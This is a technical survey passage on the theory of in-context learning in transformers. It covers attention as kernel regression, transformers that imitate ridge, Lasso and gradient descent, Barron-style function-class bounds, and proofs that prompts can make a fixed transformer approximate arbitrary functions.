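Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the outputs 0, 1 and 4, their squares, and let $h = 0.5$. At the query 1, the middle demonstration has weight 1 and each neighbour has weight $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The estimate is

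$$\frac{0.135\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 + 0.135\cdot 4}{1 + 2\cdot 0.135} \approx 1.21,$$

while the true value is 1. The estimate is too high because the curve bends upwards, so the two neighbours have an average output of 2. A bandwidth of 0.25 almost removes the error at this point, but it leaves an error at 0.5, where the estimate is 0.5 and the true value 0.25. With noisy outputs, a narrow bandwidth would also copy more of the noise. And since an average can never exceed the largest output, the estimate at the query 3 stays below 4 for any bandwidth, although $3^2 = 9$.

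The formula uses distances, whereas attention uses inner products. To get from one to the other, expand the square:

$$\|x - x_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2x^\top x_i + \|x_i\|^2.$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every demonstration and cancels in the division, but $\|x_i\|^2$ cancels only if all keys have the same length. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that queries and keys have length one, which makes softmax attention with scores $x^\top x_i/h^2$ exactly the Gaussian estimator. Wang, Shi and Fox note that engineers already normalize queries and keys to stabilize the training of large language models.

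In the example with squares, the keys have different lengths, and plain inner products give the scores 0, 4 and 8. Nearly all the weight goes to the input 2, and the prediction is 3.94. Adding the coordinate $-\|x_i\|^2/2$ to each key and a 1 to the query changes the scores to 0, 2 and 0, which brings the prediction back to 1.21. The average must again exclude the query token, because its empty output slot would otherwise count as an observed zero.

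Transformers usually divide scores by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Santos and colleagues show that this corresponds to a bandwidth of $h = d^{1/4}$. For 64 coordinates, $h$ is about 2.8, but two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so the best possible match would get only 1.28 times the weight of the worst. A head with normalized keys therefore needs a larger scale on its scores to pick out particular demonstrations.

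*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) explains that Nadaraya–Watson regression measures similarity only by the distance between inputs, whereas attention also uses the outputs to learn its measure of similarity. Training can therefore make a head ignore a coordinate that does not affect the answer. The kernel also need not be Gaussian. Santos and colleagues show that several sparse forms of attention, which give most tokens a weight of exactly zero, correspond to kernels that are zero beyond a certain distance. With a kernel that reaches zero at distance 1, the prediction in the example above would be exactly 1.

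The average is closely related to gradient descent. If we replace the inner product in the one-step formula with a kernel $k$, the prediction becomes $(\eta/n)\sum_i y_i\, k(x_i, x)$. Softmax attention divides the same sum by $\sum_i k(x_i, x)$. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) interprets the result as one step of kernel gradient descent whose learning rate adapts to the context. The rate is higher for a query far from the demonstrations because all the kernel values are small.

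### Ridge regression and Lasso

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, turned the gradient-descent idea into a general method with explicit error bounds. Their attention replaces the softmax with a ReLU divided by the number of tokens. In their theorem on ridge regression, $\lambda$ is the penalty added to the average squared error, and all eigenvalues of $G/n$ lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A transformer with at most three heads per layer and

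$$\left\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B_x B_w}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 1 \text{ layers}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\beta + \lambda}{\alpha + \lambda},$$

then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the ridge prediction. $B_x$ bounds the length of the inputs, and $B_w$ is at least twice the length of the ridge coefficients.

The condition number $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the inputs cover the different directions. In the two-demonstration example without a penalty, it is 1 for the perpendicular inputs and about 6.9 for the overlapping ones. The formula guarantees an error of at most 0.01 at the query (3, 1) after about 15 layers in the perpendicular case and about 90 in the overlapping one. For comparison, GPT-3 has 96 layers. The bound is conservative, since gradient descent at $\eta = 1$ reaches that accuracy in 24 steps on the overlapping inputs. A positive penalty lowers $\kappa$ and therefore the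 number of layers the formula requires.

Bai and colleagues show that when ridge regression is Bayes-optimal, as it is for normally distributed coefficients and noise, a transformer can come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible risk with a number of layers proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ has to match the noise, which means $\lambda = d\sigma^2/n$ if the coefficients have variance $1/d$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$.

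Lasso replaces the squared penalty with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. This suits functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Each step of the algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount $t$, stopping at zero. An MLP can compute this second part exactly, because it turns a coefficient $w$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(w - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w - t)$.

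The general Lasso construction needs a number of layers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, far more than the ridge regression construction, where the number grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. But Lasso can need fewer demonstrations, because if only $s$ of the $d$ coefficients are nonzero, the number needed grows like $s \log d$. For 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, $s \log d$ is about 35, whereas least squares needs at least 1,000 demonstrations to determine all the coefficients.

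Each layer in these constructions only approximates a gradient step, so the errors could build up. Bai and colleagues prove that, for smooth convex problems, if each step is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then $L$ steps are off by at most a constant times $L\varepsilon$. A problem is convex if the straight line between any two points on its error surface never runs below the surface, so the surface has no separate valleys. With a suitable learning rate, a gradient step on a smooth convex surface never moves two starting points further apart, so later steps don't amplify an early error.

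### Choosing between algorithms

A statistician who doesn't know the noise level cannot set the ridge penalty in advance. Bai and colleagues show two ways that one transformer can choose it from the prompt. In the first, the transformer splits the demonstrations into two groups and runs several algorithms in parallel on one group, such as ridge regression with different penalties. It then measures their errors on the other group and uses the algorithm with the smallest error to answer the query. For linear functions with several possible noise levels, this comes close to the lowest possible risk. However, the demonstrations in the second group don't help with the fit.

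The second way is to test the data before running any learning algorithm. For example, a transformer can check whether the outputs in the prompt are all 0 or 1, then apply logistic regression, a standard classification method, if they are, or linear regression if they are not.

Bai and colleagues also trained transformers on linear functions with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. A transformer trained on only one noise level did nearly as well as possible at that level, but worse at the other. A transformer trained on both approached the best possible error on each. With 20 demonstrations, it did better than ridge regression with any single fixed penalty. This is good evidence that trained transformers adapt to the noise in the prompt, though the error curves alone don't show whether they adapt by comparing candidates on held-out demonstrations.

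### Polynomials and splines

Linear regression can also fit curves if it uses features of the input instead of the input itself. Every polynomial of degree $d$, for example, is linear in the features $1, x, x^2, \dots, x^d$. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that computes such features with attention. Its early layers multiply entries of the tokens to build the powers of $x$, and a polynomial of degree $d$ needs a number of layers proportional to $\log d$. The multiplication is exact, whereas a ReLU network can only approximate it and needs more layers for more precision.

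A final linear attention layer then predicts

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, v(x_i)^\top\Big)\, \Sigma^{-1} v(x),$$

where $v(x)$ is the list of features and $\Sigma$ is the average of $v(x)v(x)^\top$ over the distribution of inputs. This is the one-step formula with preconditioning, and it has the same weakness, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ is fixed in the weights. Suppose the features are 1 and $x$, the inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the demonstrations happen to be −1 → −1 and 1 → 1. Least squares finds the function $x$. The attention layer returns $3x$, because the average of $x^2$ is 1 in this prompt and only 1/3 over the whole distribution. With more demonstrations the two averages approach each other, and this part of the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$.

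The same method works for splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces. In the simplest case the pieces are straight lines, and the features are shifted and rescaled copies of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2),$$

a triangular bump that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two attention layers without any MLPs are enough to build these features and do the regression. The main drawback of both constructions is that the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Hsu and colleagues say that this is almost certainly more than practice requires, and in their experiments with polynomials of degree 4, a fixed set of four heads scaled similarly.

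Ching and colleagues combine polynomial features, kernel weights and gradient descent in one construction. Their transformer fits a polynomial around the query and gives nearby demonstrations more weight. For the three squares, a local quadratic with Gaussian weights would give exactly 1 at the query 1 and 9 at the query 3, where the Nadaraya–Watson average fails. The first three blocks of the transformer measure each input's position relative to the query and compute the square roots of the kernel weights. Further blocks approximate the powers in the polynomial, and the remaining blocks use gradient descent to fit it without inverting a matrix.

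The fitting problem is very likely to be strongly convex, meaning that its error surface curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Each gradient step therefore removes a fixed share of the remaining error, so the number of steps grows only like $\log n$. The total number of weights also grows like $\log n$, whereas in earlier constructions based on Nadaraya–Watson averages or splines it grew like a power of $n$.

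### Gradient descent on neural networks

Features chosen in advance may not suit the function being learned. A neural network learns its own features, and a transformer can approximate the training of such a network within a single prompt. Wu, Su and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*) construct a transformer with $(2N+4)L$ layers that approximates $L$ gradient steps on a ReLU network with $N$ layers. For each step, some layers compute the ReLU network's outputs on the demonstrations, others backpropagate to compute the gradient, and the last layers update the network's weights.

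Every token has to store all of those weights, and a network with three layers, hidden layers of 100 units, and 20 inputs and outputs has 14,000 of them. A hundred gradient steps would take 1,000 transformer layers. Wu and colleagues also give a version with softmax attention that needs $4L$ layers. In their experiments with networks of three, four and six layers, trained transformers predicted as well as networks trained directly on the same data, but the transformers did not always learn the theoretical construction.

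*In-context Learning on Function Classes Unveiled for Transformers* (Wang, Jiang and Li, 2024) obtains a similar result for other activation functions and compares shallow networks with deep ones. A transformer that imitates the training of a two-layer network may need an enormous number of heads to learn a function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. It needs fewer if it imitates the training of a deeper, narrower network.

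Their guarantee for many steps makes the demanding assumption that the network's error is strongly convex in its weights. A strongly convex function has only one lowest point, but a network's error can have several, because swapping two different hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights without changing the network's function. The assumption can therefore hold at most in a limited region of weights, and gradient descent has to start there. Without convexity, small errors can grow with each step. If they grew by 10 percent per step, they would be almost 14,000 times larger after a hundred steps. Bai and colleagues' bound for two-layer networks accordingly grows exponentially with the number of steps.

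### An imitation is only as good as the original

Adding layers and heads brings the transformer closer to the algorithm it imitates, but this doesn't help if the algorithm gives a bad answer. For example, if all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms start at zero, every gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. A transformer that perfectly imitated gradient descent on this network would predict zero for every prompt.

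Li and colleagues point out that methods such as gradient descent have general guarantees of reaching the best solution mainly for convex problems, which is why most of the earlier theory dealt with linear regression. Polynomials and splines extend linear regression to curved functions, and the problem stays convex because the prediction is still linear in the coefficients.

The limit applies to what the proofs guarantee, and trained transformers can do better than the algorithms in those proofs. Ching and colleagues tested a trained transformer on random smooth functions of three variables. With 15 to 35 demonstrations, it had a lower risk than a carefully tuned local cubic fit. One likely reason is that the transformer had trained on functions from the same distribution, while the local fit relied only on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The constructions also don't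 establish that language models use gradient descent.

For broader classes of functions, one can look for features that suit every function in the class, leaving only the coefficients to be found from the prompt. Li and colleagues use Lasso to find the coefficients, so the problem the transformer has to solve remains convex.

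## Can one transformer learn a broad class of functions from noisy examples?

Li and colleagues proved that one transformer can predict well for every function in a class, as long as the class isn't too rich. One measure of richness they use is the frequencies that the functions contain. The other is how many functions and inputs a finite list must include to represent the class closely.

In this setting, the inputs $x_i$ are vectors of length at most 1, drawn independently from the same distribution. The outputs are $y_i = f(x_i) + z_i$, where the noise $z_i$ has mean zero, typical size $\sigma$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. From here on, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $n$ the number of features and $L$ the number of layers.

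### The frequencies in a class

Most well-behaved functions are sums of waves. In symbols,

$$f(x) = \int e^{i\omega^\top x}\, F_f(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

where the vector $\omega$ gives a wave's direction and frequency, and $|F_f(\omega)|$ gives its strength. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that the quantity

$$C_f = \int \|\omega\|\, |F_f(\omega)|\, d\omega$$

determines how easily a network with one hidden layer can approximate $f$. For $\cos(kx)$ it equals $k$, so faster waves count for more. A network with $m$ sigmoid units (smooth steps from 0 to 1) can reach a mean squared error of at most $(2C_f)^2/m$ on the unit ball. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites the same rate as $m^{-1/2}$, because it does not square the error.

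The number of inputs $d$ doesn't appear in this rate, but $C_f$ can depend on it. For the bell-shaped function $\exp(-2\|x\|^2)$, $C_f$ is about 1.6 with one input and 8.8 with 20. For other functions, $C_f$ grows much faster.

Barron's quantity describes a single function. Li and colleagues extend it to a class $\mathcal F$:

$$C_{\mathcal F} = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|f(0)| + \int \|\omega\| \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|F_f(\omega)|\, d\omega.$$

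The supremum is inside the integral, so at each frequency the formula uses the largest strength of any function in the class. $C_{\mathcal F}$ is finite only if one function of frequency bounds the strengths of all the functions in the class and has a finite integral after multiplication by $\|\omega\|$.

Shifting a function sideways changes the phases of its waves but not their strengths, so a class that contains every shifted copy of the bell-shaped function has the same integral as the original. The integral can be much larger for a class whose functions have different frequencies. Take the ten functions $\cos(2\pi k x)$ for $k = 1, \dots, 10$. None has a $C_f$ above 63 on its own, but they share no frequencies, so their contributions add up and $C_{\mathcal F}$ is about 347. The error bound contains the square of this number, so it is about 30 times larger for the ten functions together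 than for the one with the highest frequency alone.

### The covering number

The second measure of richness is a covering number. An $\varepsilon$-cover of the class is a finite list of function-input pairs such that every pair of a function in the class and an input in the unit ball lies within $\varepsilon$ of some pair on the list. The covering number $|\mathcal N_\varepsilon|$ is the length of the list, and the theorem uses only its logarithm.

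For example, lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1, and inputs in the same range, can be represented by 148 evenly spaced slopes and 148 evenly spaced inputs. Each slope and each input is then within 0.007 of a listed value. The list has 21,904 pairs, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 10. For linear functions of 20 inputs, with coefficient vectors of length at most 1, the corresponding logarithm is at most about 122 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, by a standard estimate.

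### The theorem

For a class with finite $C_{\mathcal F}$, Li and colleagues construct a transformer with a fixed number of attention heads per layer. For every $f$ in the class, with high probability over the demonstrations, its risk is at most a constant times

$$C_{\mathcal F}(C_{\mathcal F}+\sigma)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}} + \frac{n}{L}\right) + C_{\mathcal F}^2\,\frac{\log|\mathcal N_\varepsilon|}{n}.$$

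The number of features $n$ must be at least of order $\log|\mathcal N_\varepsilon|$, and $\varepsilon$ can be about as large as $\sqrt{\log N/N} + n/L$. The risk here measures error against the true value $f(x)$, so it excludes the noise in new observations.

The first term is the error from having only $N$ noisy demonstrations. The second comes from stopping an iterative calculation after $L$ layers, and the third from using only $n$ features. All three can be made as small as desired, but adding features increases the second term unless the transformer also gets deeper.

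The guarantee holds for each function in the class, not just on average over a prior. The risk is still an average over queries, so the transformer may do badly in regions where inputs are rare.

### Features that serve every function

The proof first looks for a set of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ from which every function in the class can be put together:

$$f(x) \approx f(0) + \sum_{j=1}^n \rho_j\, \phi_j(x).$$

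The coefficients $\rho_j$ depend on $f$, but the features do not.

Step functions are a good choice of features. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and four features switch from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/8$, $3/8$, $5/8$ and $7/8$. With coefficients $1/16$, $3/16$, $5/16$ and $7/16$, their sum is a staircase that follows $x^2$. With all four coefficients equal to $1/4$, it follows $x$. Neither staircase is accurate, since at $x = 0.7$ they give 0.56 and 0.75 where the true values are 0.49 and 0.7, but more steps reduce the error. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1 in both cases, and would still do so with a thousand steps, because the staircase would still climb from 0 to 1.

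With several inputs, each step has a direction $u$ as well as a threshold $t$. A steep sigmoid of $u^\top x - t$ is close to 0 on one side of a flat boundary and close to 1 on the other. A wave varies in only one direction, so a sum of steps in that direction can reproduce it. A function made of many waves needs steps in many directions. The total height of all the steps is at most a constant times $C_f$.

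A finite transformer cannot store infinitely many steps, so the proof samples $n$ of them at random. A natural way is to draw the frequency $\omega$ with probability proportional to $\|\omega\|\sup_f|F_f(\omega)|$, which favors frequencies that are important for some function in the class, and then draw a threshold between −1 and 1. Each function has its own coefficients for the sampled steps. Each coefficient is at most about $2C_{\mathcal F}/n$ in absolute value, so their absolute values sum to at most about $2C_{\mathcal F}$. Without the common ceiling, a function could contain a strong wave at a frequency that is almost never drawn, and the few sampled steps near that frequency would need huge coefficients.

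For one function at one input, the sum of the $n$ terms is a sample average, so its mean squared error is at most a constant times $C_{\mathcal F}^2/n$, by the usual rule for the variance of an average. This argument is known in approximation theory as Maurey's lemma, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it to explain Barron's rate. But the same draw has to work for every function and input. The probability of a large error at any one function-input pair falls exponentially with $n$, so $n$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs to make it likely that no pair has a large error. This is how the covering number enters the bound. Because a random draw succeeds with positive probability, some fixed set of $n$ features must work for the whole class, and the proof stores that set in the transformer.

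### Finding the coefficients with Lasso

Once the features are fixed, learning $f$ is linear regression. In the staircase example, four noise-free demonstrations of $x^2$ at the inputs $1/4$, $1/2$, $3/4$ and $1$ have outputs $1/16$, $4/16$, $9/16$ and $16/16$. Only the first step is on at the first input, so its coefficient must be $1/16$. At each later input one more step is on, and its coefficient is the rise in the output. The other three coefficients are therefore $3/16$, $5/16$ and $7/16$, so all four are the same as before.

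With noisy outputs and as many features as demonstrations, an exact fit would copy the noise. The transformer therefore solves the Lasso problem, which minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i - \phi(x_i)^\top\rho\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\rho_j|,$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the features, including a constant one for $f(0)$.

Li and colleagues use Lasso because it works well when the coefficients have a small absolute sum. Lasso is more often used to find the few coefficients that matter, but here many may matter, since the random construction spreads a function's weight thinly over all $n$ features. When some good set of coefficients has an absolute sum of at most $B$, Lasso's risk exceeds the risk of those coefficients by at most about $B\sigma\sqrt{\log n/N}$. This bound depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, and it holds even when features are highly correlated.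 The tradeoff is that the bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

### Layers as proximal gradient steps

The remaining layers solve the Lasso problem by repeating

$$\rho \leftarrow \text{shrink}\Big(\rho + \frac{2\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i - \phi(x_i)^\top\rho\big)\,\phi(x_i)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. The shrinking operation then moves the coefficients towards zero, as in Bai and colleagues' Lasso construction. Statisticians call the combination a proximal gradient step.

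The gradient is an average over demonstrations, so attention is suited to computing it. Li and colleagues' attention passes each score through the logistic function $\sigma_{\text{attn}}(t) = e^t/(1+e^t)$ and divides by the number of tokens. The gradient requires the product $\phi(x_i)^\top\rho$ itself, which can be approximated because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, with slope $1/4$. If the true score is 2, a head can scale it down by 100 and compute the logistic function of 0.02, which is 0.50499983. A second head helps subtract 0.5, and multiplying the result by 400 gives 1.9999.

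This can take many iterations. In the staircase example with $\eta = 0.2$, the first gradient step gives the coefficients 0.19, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.10 before they are shrunk, almost the reverse of the correct order. This happens because the step functions overlap and the first is on at every input, so every output contributes to its coefficient. Later iterations correct this slowly. Without the penalty, the slowest-decaying part of the error shrinks by less than 3 percent per iteration, and about 6 percent of it is left after a hundred.

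The term $n/L$ comes from the general guarantee for proximal gradient steps. After $L$ steps, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most $\beta\|\rho^*\|^2/(2L)$, where $\rho^*$ is the minimizer and $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the squared error. With $n$ features between 0 and 1, $\beta$ can be as large as $2n$. The norm $\|\rho^*\|$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\rho^*$, which is of the order of $C_{\mathcal F}$, so the excess is at most about $C_{\mathcal F}^2\, n/L$.

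### The size of the transformer

If we drop constants and logarithms of $N$, and set $\log|\mathcal N_\varepsilon| = 10$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{n}{L} + \frac{10}{n}.$$

Reducing each term to 0.1 takes 100 demonstrations, 100 features and 1,000 layers. Halving each term to 0.05 takes 400 demonstrations, 200 features and 4,000 layers. Depth quadruples because the transformer has to fit twice as many features twice as precisely.

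Li and colleagues' first version of the theorem had a weaker last term, with $\log|\mathcal N_\varepsilon|/n$ raised to the power $2/3$. The improvement makes a large difference to the depth:

| Each term at most | Demonstrations | Features | Layers | Features (first version) | Layers (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 316 | 3,162 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 200 | 4,000 | 894 | 17,889 |

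Even the smallest of these transformers has ten times as many layers as GPT-3, and a covering number of $e^{10}$ is barely large enough for lines through the origin. For linear functions of 20 inputs, the covering number is $e^{122}$, and the transformer in the first row would need 1,220 features and 12,200 layers.

The dropped constants can matter more than anything in the table. For shifted copies of the bell-shaped function with 20 inputs, $C_{\mathcal F}$ is about 9.8, so every term in the bound is multiplied by roughly 97 even without noise. Getting each term back to 0.1, with the covering number unchanged, would take about 940,000 demonstrations, 9,700 features and 9.4 million layers. A model that always answers zero has a risk of at most 1 on these functions, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee about them for prompts of ordinary length. These are upper bounds, so a much smaller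 transformer may do well, and the bound is better evidence of how the error scales than of how large a transformer has to be.

### What the common ceiling excludes

The functions $\cos(kx)/k$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ all have $C_f = 1$, so Barron's theorem gives them all the same error bound. But each adds 1 to the integral in $C_{\mathcal F}$, which is therefore infinite. The in-context learning theorem thus excludes this class, and with it the larger class of all functions with $C_f \le 1$.

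With one input, this exclusion is mostly a technicality. The functions beyond $k = 100$ never exceed 0.01 in absolute value, so we could replace them with zero and apply the theorem to the rest. But in $d$ dimensions, the number of frequencies up to a limit $K$ grows like $K^d$, so far too many remain even after we cut off the high ones.

A second result in Barron's 1993 paper makes this obstacle look fundamental. If the features are fixed in advance and only the coefficients may change, no choice of $n$ features can bring the squared error below the order of $n^{-2/d}$ for all functions with the same bound on $C_f$. With $d = 20$ inputs, halving that error takes about a thousand times as many features. Barron's rate of $1/m$ avoids this problem because the network's hidden units can be different for each function. Li and colleagues fix the features before the prompt arrives, so they need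 a class of functions for which fixed features are enough, which the common ceiling guarantees.

For some useful classes, the supremum increases the constant only modestly. Linear functions grow without limit, so they must first be modified to fade out smoothly outside the unit ball, which contains all the inputs. If all linear functions of 20 variables with coefficient vectors of length 1 fade out in the same way, $C_{\mathcal F}$ is about 5.5 times as large as $C_f$ for any one of them. In general, this factor grows like $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of variables.

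### Smoothness alone is not enough

A statistician might prefer to assume only that the function has a few bounded derivatives, such as two. The logarithm of the covering number then grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/s}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $s$ is the number of derivatives. When the first two terms of the simplified bound are 0.1 each, $\varepsilon$ can be about 0.2. With two derivatives, $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/s}$ is then about 2 for one input and almost 10 million for 20 inputs. With 20 inputs, the transformer would need about 100 million features and a billion layers.

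The common ceiling is even more restrictive for such classes. At each high frequency $\omega$, a class defined by $s$ bounded derivatives contains some function with a wave of strength about $\|\omega\|^{-s}$. The integral in $C_{\mathcal F}$ therefore converges only if $s > d + 1$, which means more than 21 derivatives for $d = 20$ inputs. For a single function, a little over half as many are enough to make $C_f$ finite.

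So high dimension can still make learning harder, even though $d$ doesn't appear in the displayed bound. The bound is good for classes whose functions have much the same frequencies and differ in a moderate number of ways.

### Softmax attention and dependent demonstrations

The theorem assumes logistic attention, but most language models use softmax attention. In logistic attention, each demonstration's weight depends only on its own score, whereas softmax weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. The theorem also assumes that demonstrations are independent, but people who write prompts often choose similar examples. If 90 of 100 demonstrations repeat the first ten inputs, the prompt provides examples of the function at only ten points.

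*Transformers with Signatures* (Cheng, Guo and Hambly, 2026) removes both restrictions in a related setting. The inputs are paths, such as a share price over a day. In one task, each demonstration pairs a price path with the payoff of an undisclosed financial option, and the model has to predict the payoff for a new path.

Instead of random sigmoids, they use the path's signature, a list of repeated integrals along the path. The first level records the total change in each coordinate. The second level includes the integral of the price over time, from which the average price can be computed. Linear combinations of enough such terms can approximate any continuous function on a compact set of paths. Cheng and colleagues show that the same list of terms works for every function in a class if the class has a finite cover at every scale. Their general result doesn't assume a common limit on the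 functions' frequencies, but it doesn't say how many levels a given accuracy requires. For a path with $d$ coordinates, $M$ levels leave $(d+1)^M$ features after redundant terms are removed, so four levels give 16 features for one price and 194,481 for twenty prices.

The rest of the construction is the same, with layers that imitate Lasso. Each layer has two softmax heads with causal attention, and the query comes last, so it can use all the demonstrations. The prompt starts with an extra token of zeros. This token adds nothing to an attention average, but it can receive most of the weight. Each demonstration's weight then depends almost entirely on its own score, much as in logistic attention. Switching to softmax therefore doesn't appear to be a serious obstacle.

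Cheng and colleagues also allow the demonstrations to be successive pieces of one random process, so each path can depend on earlier ones. They replace the independence assumption with the assumption that certain averages of the signature terms converge as $N$ grows, and they verify this for several standard random processes, including one often used to model interest rates.

Their error bound is on the order of $\epsilon^2 + 1/N + \epsilon_{\text{TF}}^2$. The first term comes from approximating the function with signatures, and the last from imitating Lasso, which a suitable transformer can do as precisely as desired. The middle term falls much faster than Li and colleagues' $1/\sqrt N$. With 100 demonstrations and constants dropped, it is 0.01 instead of 0.1. The rate is faster because it assumes that a few signature terms are enough to approximate the function well, so Lasso needs to estimate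 only a few coefficients. Li and colleagues allow the weight to be spread over all the features. For broad classes of smooth functions, Ching and colleagues obtain optimal statistical rates with the local polynomial fit described earlier.

In experiments on sparse regression and several financial tasks, transformers with signature features matched or outperformed standard transformers that had many more trainable weights. This suggests that good shared features make in-context learning easier, though the experiments did not test Li and colleagues' random sigmoids.

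### Does the theorem go beyond imitating algorithms?

Li and colleagues present their theorem as free of the limits that earlier constructions inherit from the algorithms they imitate.

This is true of the functions but not of the computation. A staircase in 20 dimensions can follow curved and oscillating functions that no linear regression on the raw inputs could fit. But Li and colleagues say that the last step of the construction borrows from the earlier theory and that nearly all the layers imitate proximal gradient descent. The Lasso problem those layers solve is also convex.

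The error bound also depends on the algorithm. Accelerated versions of proximal gradient descent, which use the previous iterate to build up momentum, reduce the error at a rate of $1/L^2$ instead of $1/L$. If a transformer could imitate one exactly, the term $n/L$ would become $n/L^2$, and about 32 layers would reduce it as much as the 1,000 layers in the first row of the table. Accelerated methods are more sensitive to small errors in each step, so the real gain might be smaller. A better algorithm would still give a tighter bound, which seems to contradict the claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the algorithm's effectiveness.

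The main advance in Li and colleagues' theorem is a general condition under which one finite set of features serves a whole class of functions, along with a bound on how many features it takes. Earlier constructions used the raw inputs, polynomials or splines as features. Wu and colleagues' transformers instead imitate the training of an entire neural network. The network can adapt its features to each new function, but the optimization problem is again non-convex. Barron's lower bound suggests that some such adaptation is necessary for classes without a common ceiling.

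The construction does not show how a model would acquire the features in practice. In the proof, someone who knows the function class draws them at random and writes them into the weights. A language model would have to learn them during pretraining, from text in which function classes aren't labeled. Li and colleagues list training dynamics as a direction for future work. If training found such a solution, some layers would probably compute the same features for every task, and later layers would combine them differently depending on the demonstrations.

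## Can a prompt make a fixed transformer compute any chosen function?

In Li and colleagues' theorem, the demonstrations are random samples from which the transformer has to infer the function. Someone who already knows the function and the network's weights could instead design a prompt that makes the network compute it. The weights then stay the same for every task, and the prompt determines which function the network computes, as the weights do in Cybenko's theorem.

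Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that this is possible with a single attention head. They construct the weights by hand, so "pretrained" in the title means only that the weights are fixed in advance. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), gives the general definition. An architecture is a universal in-context approximator for a class of functions if its weights can be set so that, for every function $f$ in the class and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some prompt keeps the model's output within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every input. The weights may not depend on $f$ or $\varepsilon$, so higher precision takes a longer prompt but never a larger model.

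### What a prompt can and cannot change

Petrov set out to prove the opposite, that prompting has a fundamental limit, and he did find one. Suppose a token gives the prompt a share $s$ of its attention. The head's output is then

$$(1-s)\cdot(\text{output without the prompt}) + s\cdot(\text{average over the prompt}).$$

The prompt can't change how the rest of the attention is divided among the user's tokens. If a token attends to two of them with weights 0.75 and 0.25, a prompt that takes half the attention leaves 0.375 and 0.125, still a ratio of three to one. In experiments, a model couldn't learn entirely new tasks even from vectors inserted at every layer. A model trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable changes to the weights, learned these tasks easily with the same number of trainable parameters.

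But $s$ and the average over the prompt both depend on the attending token. If the user's input is a single query, the output can approximate almost any function of that query, because different queries attend to different parts of the prompt.

Petrov and colleagues use this for inputs on a sphere, meaning vectors of length one. Their approximations have the form

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k\, e^{\lambda\langle x, p_k\rangle}.$$

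Each prompt vector holds a point $p_k$ on the sphere in some coordinates and an output $c_k$ in others. Because $x$ and $p_k$ have length one, each term is a Gaussian bump centered at $p_k$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the bumps narrower. Enough narrow bumps can approximate any continuous function. The construction keeps the softmax denominator nearly constant, so an ordinary attention head can compute the sum.

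The bound on the prompt length is enormous. For functions of bounded slope on a sphere of dimension $m \ge 8$, it grows like $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. With $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by more than $10^{113}$. The construction also relies on scaling vectors to any length, and Petrov acknowledges that the normalization layers of real models hinder this.

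Results of this kind don't require attention. Petrov also covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a fixed-size summary of it. He wrote a small programming language that compiles into their weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt. The transformer then works like a general-purpose computer, with the prompt as its program.

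All these proofs use weights chosen to make the network easy to control. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) also gives the first layer of its eight-layer transformer a special activation function, which greatly lowers its bound on the number of tokens in the prompt.

### Random weights are enough

Hsu and Lai showed that the weights can be random rather than designed. In the simplest version of their network, an input $x$ enters as the vector $(x, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and passes through one softmax attention head with random weights. The prediction is the last coordinate of the output.

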